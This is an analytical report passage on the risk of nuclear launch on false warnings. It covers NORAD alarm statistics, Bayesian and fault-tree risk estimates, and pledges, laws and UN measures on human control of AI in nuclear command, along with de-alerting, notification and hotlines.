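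A direct test could recreate the alarm of June 1980. One display would show 200 missiles while the satellites and radars showed none, and the person or model being tested could ask for the sensor data, telephone another command post, wait or recommend a launch. Other versions could withhold the sensor data or include a shared fault that made a second display show the same missiles. The test would also need scenarios in which the attack was real, because otherwise an adviser that dismissed every warning would get a perfect score.

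## Estimates of how often a false warning could lead to a launch

Experiments can measure how readily people accept a false warning, but the yearly risk of a launch also depends on how often serious false warnings occur. Most estimates start from the same data, NORAD's counts for the late 1970s and early 1980s, but their results differ widely. At one extreme, two kinds of sensor are estimated to raise a false alarm at the same time less than once in 19,000 years. At the other, a single long crisis is estimated to have about an even chance of producing a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack. Much of the difference comes from assumptions about how people would behave in a crisis.

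### What NORAD counted

Hart and Goldwater examined the 18 months to June 1980, when 147 possible threats led to four threat assessment conferences and no missile attack conference. The 3,703 routine conferences in that period are a poor measure of danger, because officers held them when a sensor picked up something harmless or when staff moved or adjusted a sensor in a way that might produce odd readings.

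GAO lists a fifth threat assessment conference, on 6 June 1980. The Senate count of four is probably right, because NORAD's yearly totals also show two in 1979 and two in 1980. *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a thesis by a US Navy lieutenant, gives the longer series.

| Year | Routine display conferences | Display conferences on possible threats | Threat assessment conferences |
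|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |

From 1977 to 1983, 999 possible threats led to six threat assessment conferences. A separate total for 1977 to 1984 is 20,784 false indications, which is consistent with the routine column if there were about 3,000 in 1984.

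Marsh gives three reasons why the number of possible threats could have risen almost sixfold without the equipment getting worse: new sensors were more sensitive, the Soviet Union was testing more missiles, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff had changed the criteria for holding a conference. The zeros after 1980 are also hard to interpret. By the time Marsh wrote, NORAD's commander would probably look for a fault in his own equipment if the sensor site did not confirm a warning, and might never call a threat assessment conference. A repeat of the June 1980 false alarms could therefore have been missing from the last column. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) reports that NORAD had released no such figures since the mid-1980s.

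### How likely a serious alarm is to be real

Four threat assessment conferences in 18 months is a rate of 2.67 a year. NORAD's repairs should have prevented a repeat of two of them. The other two began with a falling rocket body and a Soviet training launch, and GAO thought similar errors could happen again because "no system can be built to cover all exceptions".

Bayes' rule is a formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives. For a serious alarm, it can take this form:

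chance that the alarm is real = *ad* / (*ad* + *f*)

Here *a* is the chance of an attack in some period, *d* is the chance that the system would detect it, and *f* is the expected number of serious false alarms in the same period. Assume that detection is perfect (*d* = 1) and that the chance of an attack is 1 in 10,000 a year. The chance that a serious alarm is real is then

0.0001 / (0.0001 + 2.67) ≈ 1 in 27,000

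Now assume a crisis in which an attack within the next week is 1 percent likely. At the same yearly rate, the expected number of serious false alarms in a week is 0.051, so the chance that an alarm is real becomes

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.051) ≈ 16 percent

Imperfect detection makes little difference to this result. If the system detected only 90 percent of attacks, the figure would fall to 15 percent. The result depends far more on the chance of an attack, which nobody can measure.

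A warning system can overstate the likelihood of an attack if it doesn't properly account for how rarely attacks happen. This must have happened in October 1960, when the Greenland radar picked up echoes from the moon and the system put the certainty of a massive attack at 99.9 percent (Borning, 1987, *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War*).

### Why the same alarm is more dangerous in a crisis

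The sensors and the alarm are the same in both calculations. The alarm is about 4,400 times as likely to be real in the crisis, so officers would be right to take it more seriously. But five out of six crisis alarms would still be false, and a leader who launched on every one would usually start a nuclear war by mistake.

A second piece of misleading evidence is also more dangerous in the crisis. Suppose contact with a radar station fails just after the alarm, and officers think such a failure is ten times as likely during an attack as at other times. In peacetime, the chance that the attack is real rises from 1 in 27,000 to about 1 in 2,700, and the officers can still dismiss the alarm. In the crisis, the chance rises from 16 to 66 percent.

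Borning, drawing on Bracken's history of nuclear command, describes a similar case from the night of 5 November 1956, during the Suez crisis. American headquarters in Europe received a report of unidentified jets over Turkey. Other reports described 100 Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down there, and a Soviet fleet moving through the Dardanelles. With a war under way in Egypt and Soviet troops crushing an uprising in Hungary, the reports together looked like preparations for an attack. General Andrew Goodpaster reportedly feared that the combination might set off NATO's war plan, which called for a massive nuclear attack. In fact, the jets were a flock of swans, the fighters were escorting the Syrian president, the bomber had suffered a mechanical failure, and the fleet was on a scheduled exercise.

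The 16 percent figure also assumes that false alarms are no more frequent in a crisis. They may well be more frequent, since both sides would be moving forces and crews would be tired and nervous. If the rate quadrupled, the chance that an alarm was real would fall to about 5 percent, but officers could easily trust it more instead of less.

Borning adds that two states on high alert can react to each other's precautions, so a false alarm on one side could lead to real preparations on both. He thought that in calm times the two sides had enough human checks to handle one error, or even a few, but nobody had tested the two warning systems with both sides on high alert.

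### When two sensors agree by chance

The rule that satellites and radar must agree should remove most false alarms if the two fail independently. Suppose one sensor produces 2.67 serious false alarms a year, each lasting ten minutes, and the other produces 100 a year, each lasting one minute. Two alarms overlap if the short one starts during the long one or in the minute before it, which gives a window of 11 minutes. There are 525,600 minutes in a year, so the expected number of overlaps is

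2.67 × 100 × 11 / 525,600 ≈ 0.0056 a year

Two false alarms would coincide about once every 180 years. They would also have to show roughly the same launch sites and targets, so a convincing coincidence would be even rarer.

A common-cause failure, in which one cause sets off both sensors, removes most of this protection. The table shows what happens if some of the 2.67 serious alarms are failures of this kind.

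| Serious alarms with a cause that affects both sensors | Average time between double alarms |
|---|---|
| None | 180 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 120 years |
| 1 in 100 | 31 years |
| 1 in 10 | Under 4 years |

Once 1 in 100 alarms has a cause shared by both sensors, accidental coincidences add little to the risk, and making only one sensor more reliable would do little good. Engineers would have to find the shared cause. Exercise data are an obvious candidate, because a realistic simulation would include detections by both satellites and radar.

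A crisis can weaken the rule even if the equipment works normally. Barrett and colleagues quote Blair's finding that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radar and intelligence about the enemy's intentions. Positive signs from any two of the three were enough for a high-confidence warning. In a crisis, intelligence might already point to an attack, so a single false sensor alarm would be enough to produce that warning. NORAD was also prepared to count the unexplained loss of a sensor in a crisis as a positive sign of attack.

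The relevant rate would then be 2.67 alarms a year, not one every 180 years. At that rate, a 30-day crisis has about a 20 percent chance of including at least one serious false alarm.

### Nineteen thousand years or an even chance

Marsh made a similar overlap calculation but counted far fewer alarms. She assumed that satellites and radar together produce one serious false alarm a year, and allowed three minutes to carry out a launch order. For an apparent attack by intercontinental missiles, which take about 30 minutes to arrive, a second alarm would have to begin within 27 minutes of the first. She estimated that such an overlap would happen once every 19,467 years on average, and less often if the two alarms had to come from different kinds of sensor. For submarine missiles, the window was nine minutes and the average wait was 58,400 years.

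If the president were willing to fire on a warning from one kind of sensor, the wait would fall to about a year. Marsh called this policy "launch-on-warning" and used "launch-under-attack" for waiting until two kinds of sensor agreed. Under both policies, the missiles would leave before any warhead exploded. She stressed that one year was a lower bound, because the false alarm would have to last long enough to convince the president. She concluded that launch-on-warning was too risky and that launch-under-attack was very safe.

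Her figure of 19,467 years holds only if the sensors fail independently. A president also might not wait for both sensors, because by her timetable the second would confirm a launch 5.5 to 9.5 minutes after it happened. In an attack from a nearby submarine, this would leave the president at most two and a half minutes to decide, and possibly no time at all.

In *Accidental Nuclear War*, Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) modelled the steps from a warning to a launch and found that leaders would have almost no time to decide unless they adopted launch on warning. They thought both superpowers expected to be forced into that policy in a serious crisis. Using NORAD's data on false alarms, they concluded that a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur in about half of lengthy crises.

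In a Peace Magazine interview that year, Wallace dismissed the idea of an accidental all-out war in peacetime because the weapons had too many locks. He saw the danger in a crisis, when commanders would remove the locks. He expected a decision time of less than a minute and said that one unconfirmed warning could start a war if leaders already had some reason to expect an attack. He also thought keeping a human in the loop would make no difference at that speed.

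The time available has a very large effect in a model of this kind. If the time needed to resolve an alarm follows an exponential distribution with an average of *y* minutes, the chance that an alarm is still unresolved after *w* minutes is

e^(−*w*/*y*)

The *Appendix and Supplement* by Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) takes its inputs from the earlier model, including a central value of 3.5 minutes for *y*. For the United States under launch on warning, it gives central decision times of 20.25 minutes for intercontinental missiles and 3.25 minutes for submarine missiles. About 0.3 percent of alarms would still be unresolved after the longer time, and 40 percent after the shorter one. At the 1983 rate of 255 possible threats a year, a 30-day crisis would include about 21. About eight would remain unresolved when time ran out if all of them looked like submarine attacks, but if all looked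 like attacks by intercontinental missiles, there would be only about a 6 percent chance that any would remain unresolved.

Marsh had already objected to an earlier version of this work by Sennott and Crissey. They counted every conference on a possible threat as a false alarm, whereas NORAD used the term only for more serious events. Their definition gives 999 false alarms in the seven-year series, compared with six under hers. They also assumed that retaliation would be automatic if an alarm went unresolved for too long. Marsh rejected a model by Bernard Bereanu for a similar reason. In that model, an American false alarm automatically triggered an American launch, which triggered a Soviet one.

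Marsh was right that an unresolved alarm does not launch missiles by itself, since a president can let the deadline pass. The even chance therefore looks too high as an estimate of actual launches. But she explicitly assumed peacetime conditions when she assessed the two policies, so her calculation has very little bearing on the situation that worried Wallace and his co-authors.

### A fault tree and its missing data

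Barrett and colleagues tried to cover both calm and crisis. They used a fault tree, a diagram that breaks an accident down into the events that would have to combine to cause it. In calm periods, the yearly rate of mistaken launches is

serious false alarms a year × chance that one reaches the president × chance that the president launches

Russian leaders take the president's place in the Russian half of the model. In a crisis, a minor alarm can also reach the leaders if officers don't resolve it in time. The model also includes a nuclear terrorist attack that one country mistakes for an attack by the other. Because most of the inputs are uncertain, a computer drew random values for them 10,000 times and calculated the result each time.

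| Input | Values | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a US-Russian crisis in a year | 0 to 6 percent, most likely 2 | The Cuban missile crisis as one case in 50 years |
| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | The same crisis |
| Alarms on possible threats | 43 to 255 a year | NORAD, 1977 to 1983 |
| Serious false alarms | None or two a year | NORAD, 1977 to 1983 |
| Chance that leaders launch in a calm period | One-third on average | The Norwegian rocket of 1995, with no launch |
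| Chance that leaders launch in a crisis | One-half on average | No applicable case |

In a June 2013 preprint, Barrett and colleagues estimated the risk of a mistaken launch at a median of 0.9 percent a year and a mean of 2 percent, with a 90 percent range of 0.02 to 7 percent. If the annual risk stayed constant for 50 years, the chance of a mistaken launch over that period would be about 1 percent at the bottom of the range and 97 percent at the top. When they assumed that leaders would never believe a warning in calm times, the median annual risk fell to 0.3 percent and the mean to 1 percent.

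Crises therefore account for about half of the mean risk, although the inputs imply an average of only about 14 hours of crisis a year. In this model, an hour of crisis is several hundred times as dangerous as an hour of calm. Terrorism adds little to the risk because, in the median case, alarms caused by terrorists are more than ten times rarer than ordinary false alarms, which reach the leaders about once a century.

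The weakest inputs are the chances that leaders would launch. Barrett and colleagues began by treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then adjusted for the cases in which leaders had received a false warning and not launched. After *n* such cases, the average estimate is

1 / (*n* + 2)

This is one-half with no cases and one-third with one case. These values are reasonable ways to represent ignorance, but they are not evidence that a president would launch in a third of false alarms. If Podvig is right that the 1995 alarm never reached Yeltsin, *n* falls to zero and the estimated chance of a launch, oddly, rises to one-half, because the method loses its only example of restraint. The same correction would suggest that alarms rarely reach a leader, which should lower the overall risk.

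Similarly, when Barrett and colleagues assume fewer serious alarms, the estimated risk falls by a smaller proportion than the number of alarms, because fewer past alarms mean less evidence that officers stop them.

Barrett and colleagues found that their estimate was most sensitive to decision times, the number of serious alarms, the share of alarms that seemed to involve submarine missiles, and the chance that leaders would launch. The median risk fell by about two-thirds when they assumed that both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts. They also treated Russian procedures as equivalent to American ones. If Russia would normally wait for nuclear explosions, as Podvig thinks, the estimate for Russia is probably too high.

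Several other estimates are around 1 percent a year. Martin Hellman, an American engineer, put the risk of nuclear war between the United States and Russia from all causes at that level. Lundgren (2018), in *What Are the Odds?*, estimated that the chance of nuclear war over 66 years had been more than 50 percent, or about 1 percent a year if spread evenly. That figure covers deliberate escalation and conventional wars as well as false alarms. If a long crisis occurs once every 50 years and each has an even chance of a severe alarm, the chance of such an alarm during a crisis is also 1 percent a year.

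The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it seems. Barrett and colleagues took their crisis rate from Hellman and their decision times from Wallace and colleagues, so an error in those sources would affect several estimates. The estimates also measure different risks, and the risk from false alarms alone should be lower than the risk from all causes.

### Safety or luck?

Nobody has launched a nuclear weapon because of a false alarm, but people disagree about what that record shows. Those who see it as evidence of safety can point out that the alarms ended early, since none of the 999 possible threats led to a missile attack conference. Hart and Goldwater saw the June 1980 alarms this way. Borning worried about false alarms during a crisis, but agreed that those of 1979 and 1980 had come nowhere near causing a launch.

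Others think the record makes the system look safer than it is. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, argue that the great powers avoided war during the Cold War because leaders managed a continuously high risk, sometimes barely. Their paper is about smaller wars that could draw in great powers, and it gives no numerical estimate. But it points to conditions that also matter for false alarms, such as direct communication between rivals and hours in which to decide. Past success is a poor guide to future risk if those conditions disappear.

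Statistics can set an upper limit on the risk, but not a useful lower one. If something has not happened in *n* independent trials, the highest probability consistent with that record at 95 percent confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

Barrett and colleagues applied this to the 37 years from 1975 to 2012 and got a limit of about 8 percent a year. Extending the period to 2025 lowers it to about 6 percent. The limit is very different if each alarm, rather than each year, counts as a trial.

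| What counts as a trial | Trials without a launch | Upper limit on the chance of a launch |
|---|---|---|
| A year, 1975 to 2012 | 37 | 8 percent |
| A possible threat, 1977 to 1983 | 999 | 0.3 percent |
| A threat assessment conference, 1977 to 1983 | 6 | 39 percent |
| A serious alarm in a superpower crisis, counting only November 1961 | 1 | 95 percent |

The record is good evidence that an ordinary alarm in peacetime will not cause a launch, but there have been so few serious alarms in crises that it provides almost no evidence about them. Even the peacetime limits assume that alarms are independent of one another and that conditions stay the same.

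Even if the risk of a mistaken launch were fairly high, the world would not have needed much luck to avoid one for 37 years. The chance of doing so is 69 percent if the risk is a constant 1 percent a year, and 96 percent if it is 0.1 percent. The absence of a launch therefore favours the lower risk by only 1.4 to 1, so someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should now think the lower one only slightly more likely. It would take almost 3,000 years without a mistaken launch to show with 95 percent confidence that the risk was below 0.1 percent a year.

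Near misses could provide more information, but only if analysts agree on how close each one came to nuclear war. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) lists 60 historical incidents that might have led to nuclear war, but gives no overall probability because experts disagree about how close they came.

This is why Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, recommends studying the sequence of events that would lead to a nuclear war, as engineers do for nuclear power stations. This method can estimate the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened, though he acknowledges serious difficulties in applying it to nuclear deterrence. It works best when each step has failed often enough for the failures to be counted. NORAD's figures provide such counts for the early steps, when a sensor picks up something harmless and officers dismiss it, but there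 are none for the last step, a leader's decision to launch.

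## Rules and safeguards against launch on a false warning

Nobody has data on how leaders would respond to a convincing false warning, but governments have been more willing to make promises about that decision than about any other step toward a launch. By December 2026 the United States, China, Britain and France had said that people would control the use of nuclear weapons. These promises do little to govern the software that helps produce a warning. Other measures would give leaders more time or better evidence, but the most effective of them require a state to stop relying on prompt launch.

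### The pledges of 2022 and 2024

In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, which advised the US government, recommended restrictions on AI in decisions to use nuclear weapons. Chris McGuire, then a White House official, suggested a public pledge. He recalls in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that people at the Pentagon found the idea strange. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review still committed the United States to keeping a human in the loop for actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. Britain and France adopted similar wording later that year.

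The word "informing" could cover the people and software that assess a warning, as well as the president's decision. The later statement with China is narrower. When President Biden met President Xi Jinping in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). China's official summary included the same point, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn.

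Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control at Biden's National Security Council, told ChinaTalk that he would not call Biden and Xi's 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons an agreement. The two governments put the same sentence in their accounts of a meeting, but did not define human control or provide any way to check it. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that neither country had seemed about to hand its weapons over to AI, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024). The statement still has some value, because China rarely makes commitments about its nuclear policy, and a leader who wanted to automate launches would now have to abandon a public position.

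### What American law says

Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, begins with a "sense of Congress", an opinion that creates no legal duty. In it, Congress welcomes AI as a way to strengthen early-warning networks, but calls for care to ensure that AI does not make critical weapons easier to compromise.

As a matter of policy, AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards in how weapons function or how crews validate messages from their commanders, and it should not weaken the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's decisions. These safeguards could help stop software from forging an order or firing a missile by itself, but they would not stop a president from giving a genuine order because of a false warning.

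The drafters deliberately left room for AI in warning systems. *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, published by Encode, which helped write the NDAA section, says it allows AI in early warning while people keep control of the launch decision. The section is law, but it contains no specific ban, penalty or duty to report.

In June 2026, President Trump replaced Biden's memorandum on AI in national security, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). A president cannot cancel a statute this way. Trump's memorandum orders faster military adoption of AI and a new directive on autonomous weapons, according to the Associated Press' *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It also calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command", but a warning program could meet that condition and still send a false alarm to commanders.

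The Senate Armed Services Committee approved a stricter rule that month in its defence bill for 2027. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) explains that the bill would ban the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". It would also require military AI systems to let operators supervise them, intervene and take manual control. The bill would create a repository of failures and near misses. If these rules covered warning software, the repository could give at least officials the kind of data that NORAD stopped releasing in the mid-1980s. But the office that would test the systems faced a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

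Other bills differ in how much they would cover. The Office of Senator Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act* (2026) concentrates on launch and detonation. A 2023 House and Senate proposal, reproduced in AGORA's *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act*, would also have barred funding for the use of autonomous systems without meaningful human control to choose nuclear targets. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal comes closest to covering the warning itself, because it lists any use of AI relating to nuclear command, control and communications as a "high-consequence" application (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026).

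None of these bills appears to have become law by early December 2026. The House passed its defence bill in July by 216 votes to 212, but the Senate had not taken up the committee's version since a procedural vote failed that month. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), a law firm's briefing dated 17 November, says that staff were negotiating a compromise and that both bills would expire on 3 January 2027. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* suggests that the contents were still unsettled in December. If the bills expire, the nuclear ban could easily return, because the committee based its text largely on a bill that Senator Jack Reed had introduced with a colleague, and Reed is in line to chair the committee from January.

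### The UN resolution and the states that opposed it

The UN General Assembly used broader wording than the US-China statement or the Senate bill. It demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI, in resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, adopted on 1 December 2025. This wording could cover the warning of an attack as well as the decision to launch. The Assembly also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies saying that such systems would not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use, and to voluntarily inform others how they apply those policies.

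The UN resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The committee vote a month earlier was 115 to 8, also with 44 abstentions (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The resolution is not legally binding, and no nuclear-armed state voted for it. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) lists the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea among the opponents. China, India and Pakistan abstained.

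Britain, France and the United States objected that the resolution did not reflect the benefits AI might bring to nuclear command. Their votes are only weak evidence that they want to automate a launch, because their own pledges already cover actions that inform a decision. Russia argued that the nuclear-weapon states should discuss the matter among themselves before the Assembly did. It is harder to tell what Russia would accept, because the resolution notes pledges by the other four permanent members of the Security Council but none by Russia, which inherited Perimeter.

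Pakistan objected that the resolution ignored AI risks outside nuclear command systems, as well as differences in how states manage those systems and how much they disclose.

The Assembly put the subject on its agenda again for 2026. In October India told the disarmament committee that people should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, as News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026) reports. At a conference on the treaty banning nuclear weapons, 75 states called for full human control over the weapons and warned about AI in their command systems. All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away, according to a Telugu-language report, ETV Bharat's *అణ్వాయుధాలు ఏఐ నియంత్రణలో వద్దు* (2026). The Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main treaty that includes both nuclear and non-nuclear states, did not resolve this division. Its review conference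 ended in May without consensus, as Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026) notes.

| Measure | Legal force in December 2026 | Link it protects |
|---|---|---|
| US, British and French pledges | National policy, which a government can change | Decision to reply; perhaps also the assessment of the warning |
| US-China statement | Political statement | Decision to reply |
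| Section 1638 | US law, but only a statement of policy | Irreversible act, by requiring human action to carry out an order |
| Senate committee's ban | Bill | Decision to reply |
| UN resolution 80/23 | Not binding | Classification, spread of the warning and decision to reply |

### A person in control of a false picture

A human-control pledge would rule out the fully automatic version of the American "dead hand" that Lowther and McGiffin discussed. It would have made no difference to the alarms of 1979, 1980 or 1983, because people were already in control. They recognised the errors because they had other evidence or reasons to doubt the screen, and the US-China statement does not require a state to give its officers either.

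A calculation shows how a state could keep its promise without becoming safer. Suppose a false warning reaches a president once a century, and the president launches in a third of such cases. The chance of a mistaken launch in any year is

1/100 × 1/3 = 1/300

Now suppose new software halves the number of false warnings that reach the president, but the remaining ones look so convincing that the president launches in two-thirds of cases:

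1/200 × 2/3 = 1/300

The risk is the same, and a person makes every decision. The numbers are invented, but fewer false alarms could well make people trust the remaining ones more.

In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, Isabelle Williams questions what human control means if leaders depend on AI-generated assessments or need AI to keep up with fast-moving events. Agahi sees a similar danger in conventional war. She cites the February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which killed more than 150 people, as an example of the harm that can follow when a military relies on AI assessments without properly checking the intelligence behind them.

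McGuire thinks that keeping AI out of warning systems altogether, though a simple way to close the gap, would be a serious mistake. He expects AI to be "hugely beneficial" to early warning and says the restriction should apply only to the decision to use the weapons. He has a point, since a good filter could remove many harmless satellite tracks. But these benefits are a reason to regulate AI in warning systems rather than exempt it from the rules.

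A rule could require the display to show each sensor's reading beside any combined score and to let operators see tracks a filter had rejected. It could also require developers to trace each report to its origin. The word "informing" in the American, British and French pledges could support such requirements, but the wording alone does not specify what a crew must be able to check.

### Inspecting the whole system

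The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, wants every nuclear-armed state to carry out fail-safe reviews. These are periodic, comprehensive and independent examinations of how well a state guards its nuclear and related systems against accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use.

The United States held such a review in the early 1990s, under a committee chaired by Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations. One result was that the Navy added coded locks to the launch systems of its missile submarines, so that a crew could no longer fire without a code from outside. The locks made an unauthorised launch harder but did not protect against an authorised order based on a false warning. The new review that Congress ordered in the defence act for 2022 included the system for missile warning and attack assessment.

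Williams argues that, because of AI, a review must also look beyond the formal nuclear command system. Militaries already use AI for intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support, and these uses can affect how leaders interpret a warning or judge an enemy's intentions. The review would therefore first need to find out where AI is in use and which nuclear decisions it could influence.

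Reviewers would also have to question assumptions that suited older equipment. Williams names three: that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement is central, and that testers can adequately validate the technology. Software that developers retrain when a new missile appears might behave differently from the version reviewers approved, so reviewers would need to test it again after important changes. They would also need to understand both advanced AI and nuclear forces. Williams notes that developers of advanced AI usually know little about how nuclear forces work, and that many people who run those forces or set policy for them know little about advanced AI.

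The 1980 alarms provide some evidence that outside inspection helps, since GAO's auditors examined NORAD's procedures as well as the faulty chip. But a review is useful only if someone pays for the fixes it recommends, and officials refused to buy NORAD a separate test computer before the 1979 alarm.

Fail-safe reviews could address all five links between a harmless signal and a launch, which no pledge does. But each state would inspect its own systems and probably keep the findings secret, so its rivals would have to trust that it had made improvements.

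### Ways to gain time or better evidence

In Blair's timetable, the United States would launch its silo missiles eight to ten minutes before the first warheads from Russian territory landed. Delaying the launch by just over ten minutes would therefore expose many false alarms, because the expected explosions would not occur. Several measures could provide that delay or give leaders a reason to dismiss the warning sooner.

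| Measure | What leaders gain | Link it protects | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping launch on warning | Time to see whether warheads land | Decision to reply | A leader can reverse the policy during a crisis |
| Taking missiles off high alert | Hours or days | Irreversible act | An attack could destroy the missiles before crews made them ready |
| Advance notice of launches | An explanation for a real rocket | Classification as an attack | No help when there is no rocket |
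| Sharing warning data | Another state's sensor readings | Spread of the warning | The other state could falsify the data |
| Hotlines | A direct explanation | Decision to reply | An attacker could lie |

Dropping launch on warning changes a state's plans but leaves its missiles ready to fire. De-alerting physically delays a launch, for example by removing the missiles' warheads or disabling a part that crews would need hours to restore. Since 1998, India has promoted a UN resolution that calls for de-alerting and de-targeting, which means leaving an enemy's coordinates out of a missile's guidance system. De-targeting could reduce the harm from an accidental firing, but it would not help against a false warning, because a crew ordered to retaliate would load the targets first.

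Notification is the most developed of these measures. Under their 1988 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union had to notify each other at least 24 hours before a strategic ballistic missile test and give the launch and impact areas. The 1995 alarm exposed two weaknesses. The agreement did not cover research rockets, and Norway's separate notice never reached the radar crews. States could fix both by including every rocket large enough to resemble a missile and sending notices straight to the warning centres, which would confirm receipt.

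An older agreement, from 1971, covers unplanned events. It requires the two countries to notify each other immediately if their warning systems detect unidentified objects or show signs of interference, and if this could create a risk of nuclear war. This duty is well suited to events like the solar storm of 1967. But a commander who suspects an enemy of jamming the radars may be reluctant to reveal how well the jamming is working.

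Sharing warning data could help with false alarms that do not involve a rocket. In 1983, American readings showing no launches from Montana would have contradicted the Soviet satellite's false warning. An attacker could send false reassuring data, but continuous sharing makes this harder because each side could compare the other's reports with its own observations of ordinary tests and space launches. A sudden difference would be suspicious. The two data streams would also have to remain separate, or one fault could mislead both countries.

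American and Russian officers briefly monitored US warning data together in Colorado around New Year 2000, in case computers that mishandled the new date produced false alarms. That June the two governments agreed to set up a permanent joint centre in Moscow, but it never opened.

Hotlines are quicker to set up, and Washington and Moscow have had one since 1963. At their 2024 meeting, Biden and Xi also agreed on the need to keep military channels open, including contacts between regional commanders. But a denial over a hotline is weak evidence by itself. By Bayes' rule, it changes the odds that an alarm is false by

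chance of a denial if there is no attack / chance of a denial during an attack

A denial over a hotline barely changes the odds that an attack is under way, because a surprise attacker would almost certainly deny it, just as an innocent country would. A hotline is more useful for explaining something real, such as a missile test or a command aircraft that has taken off as a precaution. After the alarm of November 1979, the United States took three weeks to reply to Brezhnev, which would have been far too slow in a crisis.

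### The deterrence objection

Opponents of de-alerting argue that it would make an attack more tempting. Silo missiles that cannot launch before an attack arrives are easy targets, and an enemy might hope to destroy them without facing full retaliation. How serious this risk is depends on what other nuclear forces the state has.

Every year since 2017, Congress has forbidden the US Air Force to deploy fewer than 400 land-based missiles. The Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?* reports that the defence act for 2026 made this minimum permanent. As an example, in which every number except the 400 missiles is invented, suppose each missile carries one warhead, an attack would destroy 90 percent of the missiles, and submarines at sea carry another 600 warheads.

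| Forces | Warheads available if the state fires on warning | Warheads left if it waits |
|---|---|---|
| 400 land-based missiles and submarines at sea | 1,000 | 640 |
| 400 land-based missiles only | 400 | 40 |

If the prospect of retaliation with 1,000 warheads would deter an enemy, the prospect of 640 very probably would too. The state without submarines has much more to lose by waiting, although 40 warheads could still destroy many cities. The objection to waiting is therefore weak for the United States and stronger for a state that depends on missiles an enemy can find.

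Launch on warning may also make a nuclear threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz group it with automated launch systems as a way for leaders to limit their own ability to hold back. Leaders who value that effect will be reluctant to give up launch on warning, even though it would limit them just as much during a false alarm.

A second objection is that de-alerting could replace the danger of a mistaken launch with a race to rearm during a crisis. If both sides had de-alerted their missiles and one started to put its warheads back, the other might take this as preparation for a strike and hurry to do the same. The side that finished first could attack while the other's missiles were still unusable.

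Supporters propose reducing this danger by making the work slow, visible and roughly equal on both sides, so that neither could gain a decisive lead before the other noticed. They also propose leaving enough submarines at sea to retaliate, which would make winning the race much less valuable. These answers are fairly convincing for two states with secure submarines and reliable ways to inspect each other's missiles, but less so without inspections, because each side would worry that the other had secretly kept some missiles ready.

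Dropping launch on warning avoids a race to put missiles back on alert, because they stay ready throughout. It also works without an agreement. If the United States waited for explosions before launching, it would be less likely to start a war by mistake, even if Russia doubted that it would wait or did not do the same. Congress's minimum allows this change, since it only sets how many missiles the Air Force must deploy. De-alerting would face a higher legal barrier, because some annual defence acts have also barred spending on lowering the missiles' alert level.

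Waiting requires that someone with authority to retaliate survive the attack, so Lowther and McGiffin's concern about a surprise strike on the leadership applies more strongly here than the concern about the silos. O'Brien's proposals for more mobile command posts and sealed orders aboard submarines would help meet this requirement. They would take time and money, whereas a president could change the plan for the silos with an order, and a successor could change it back.
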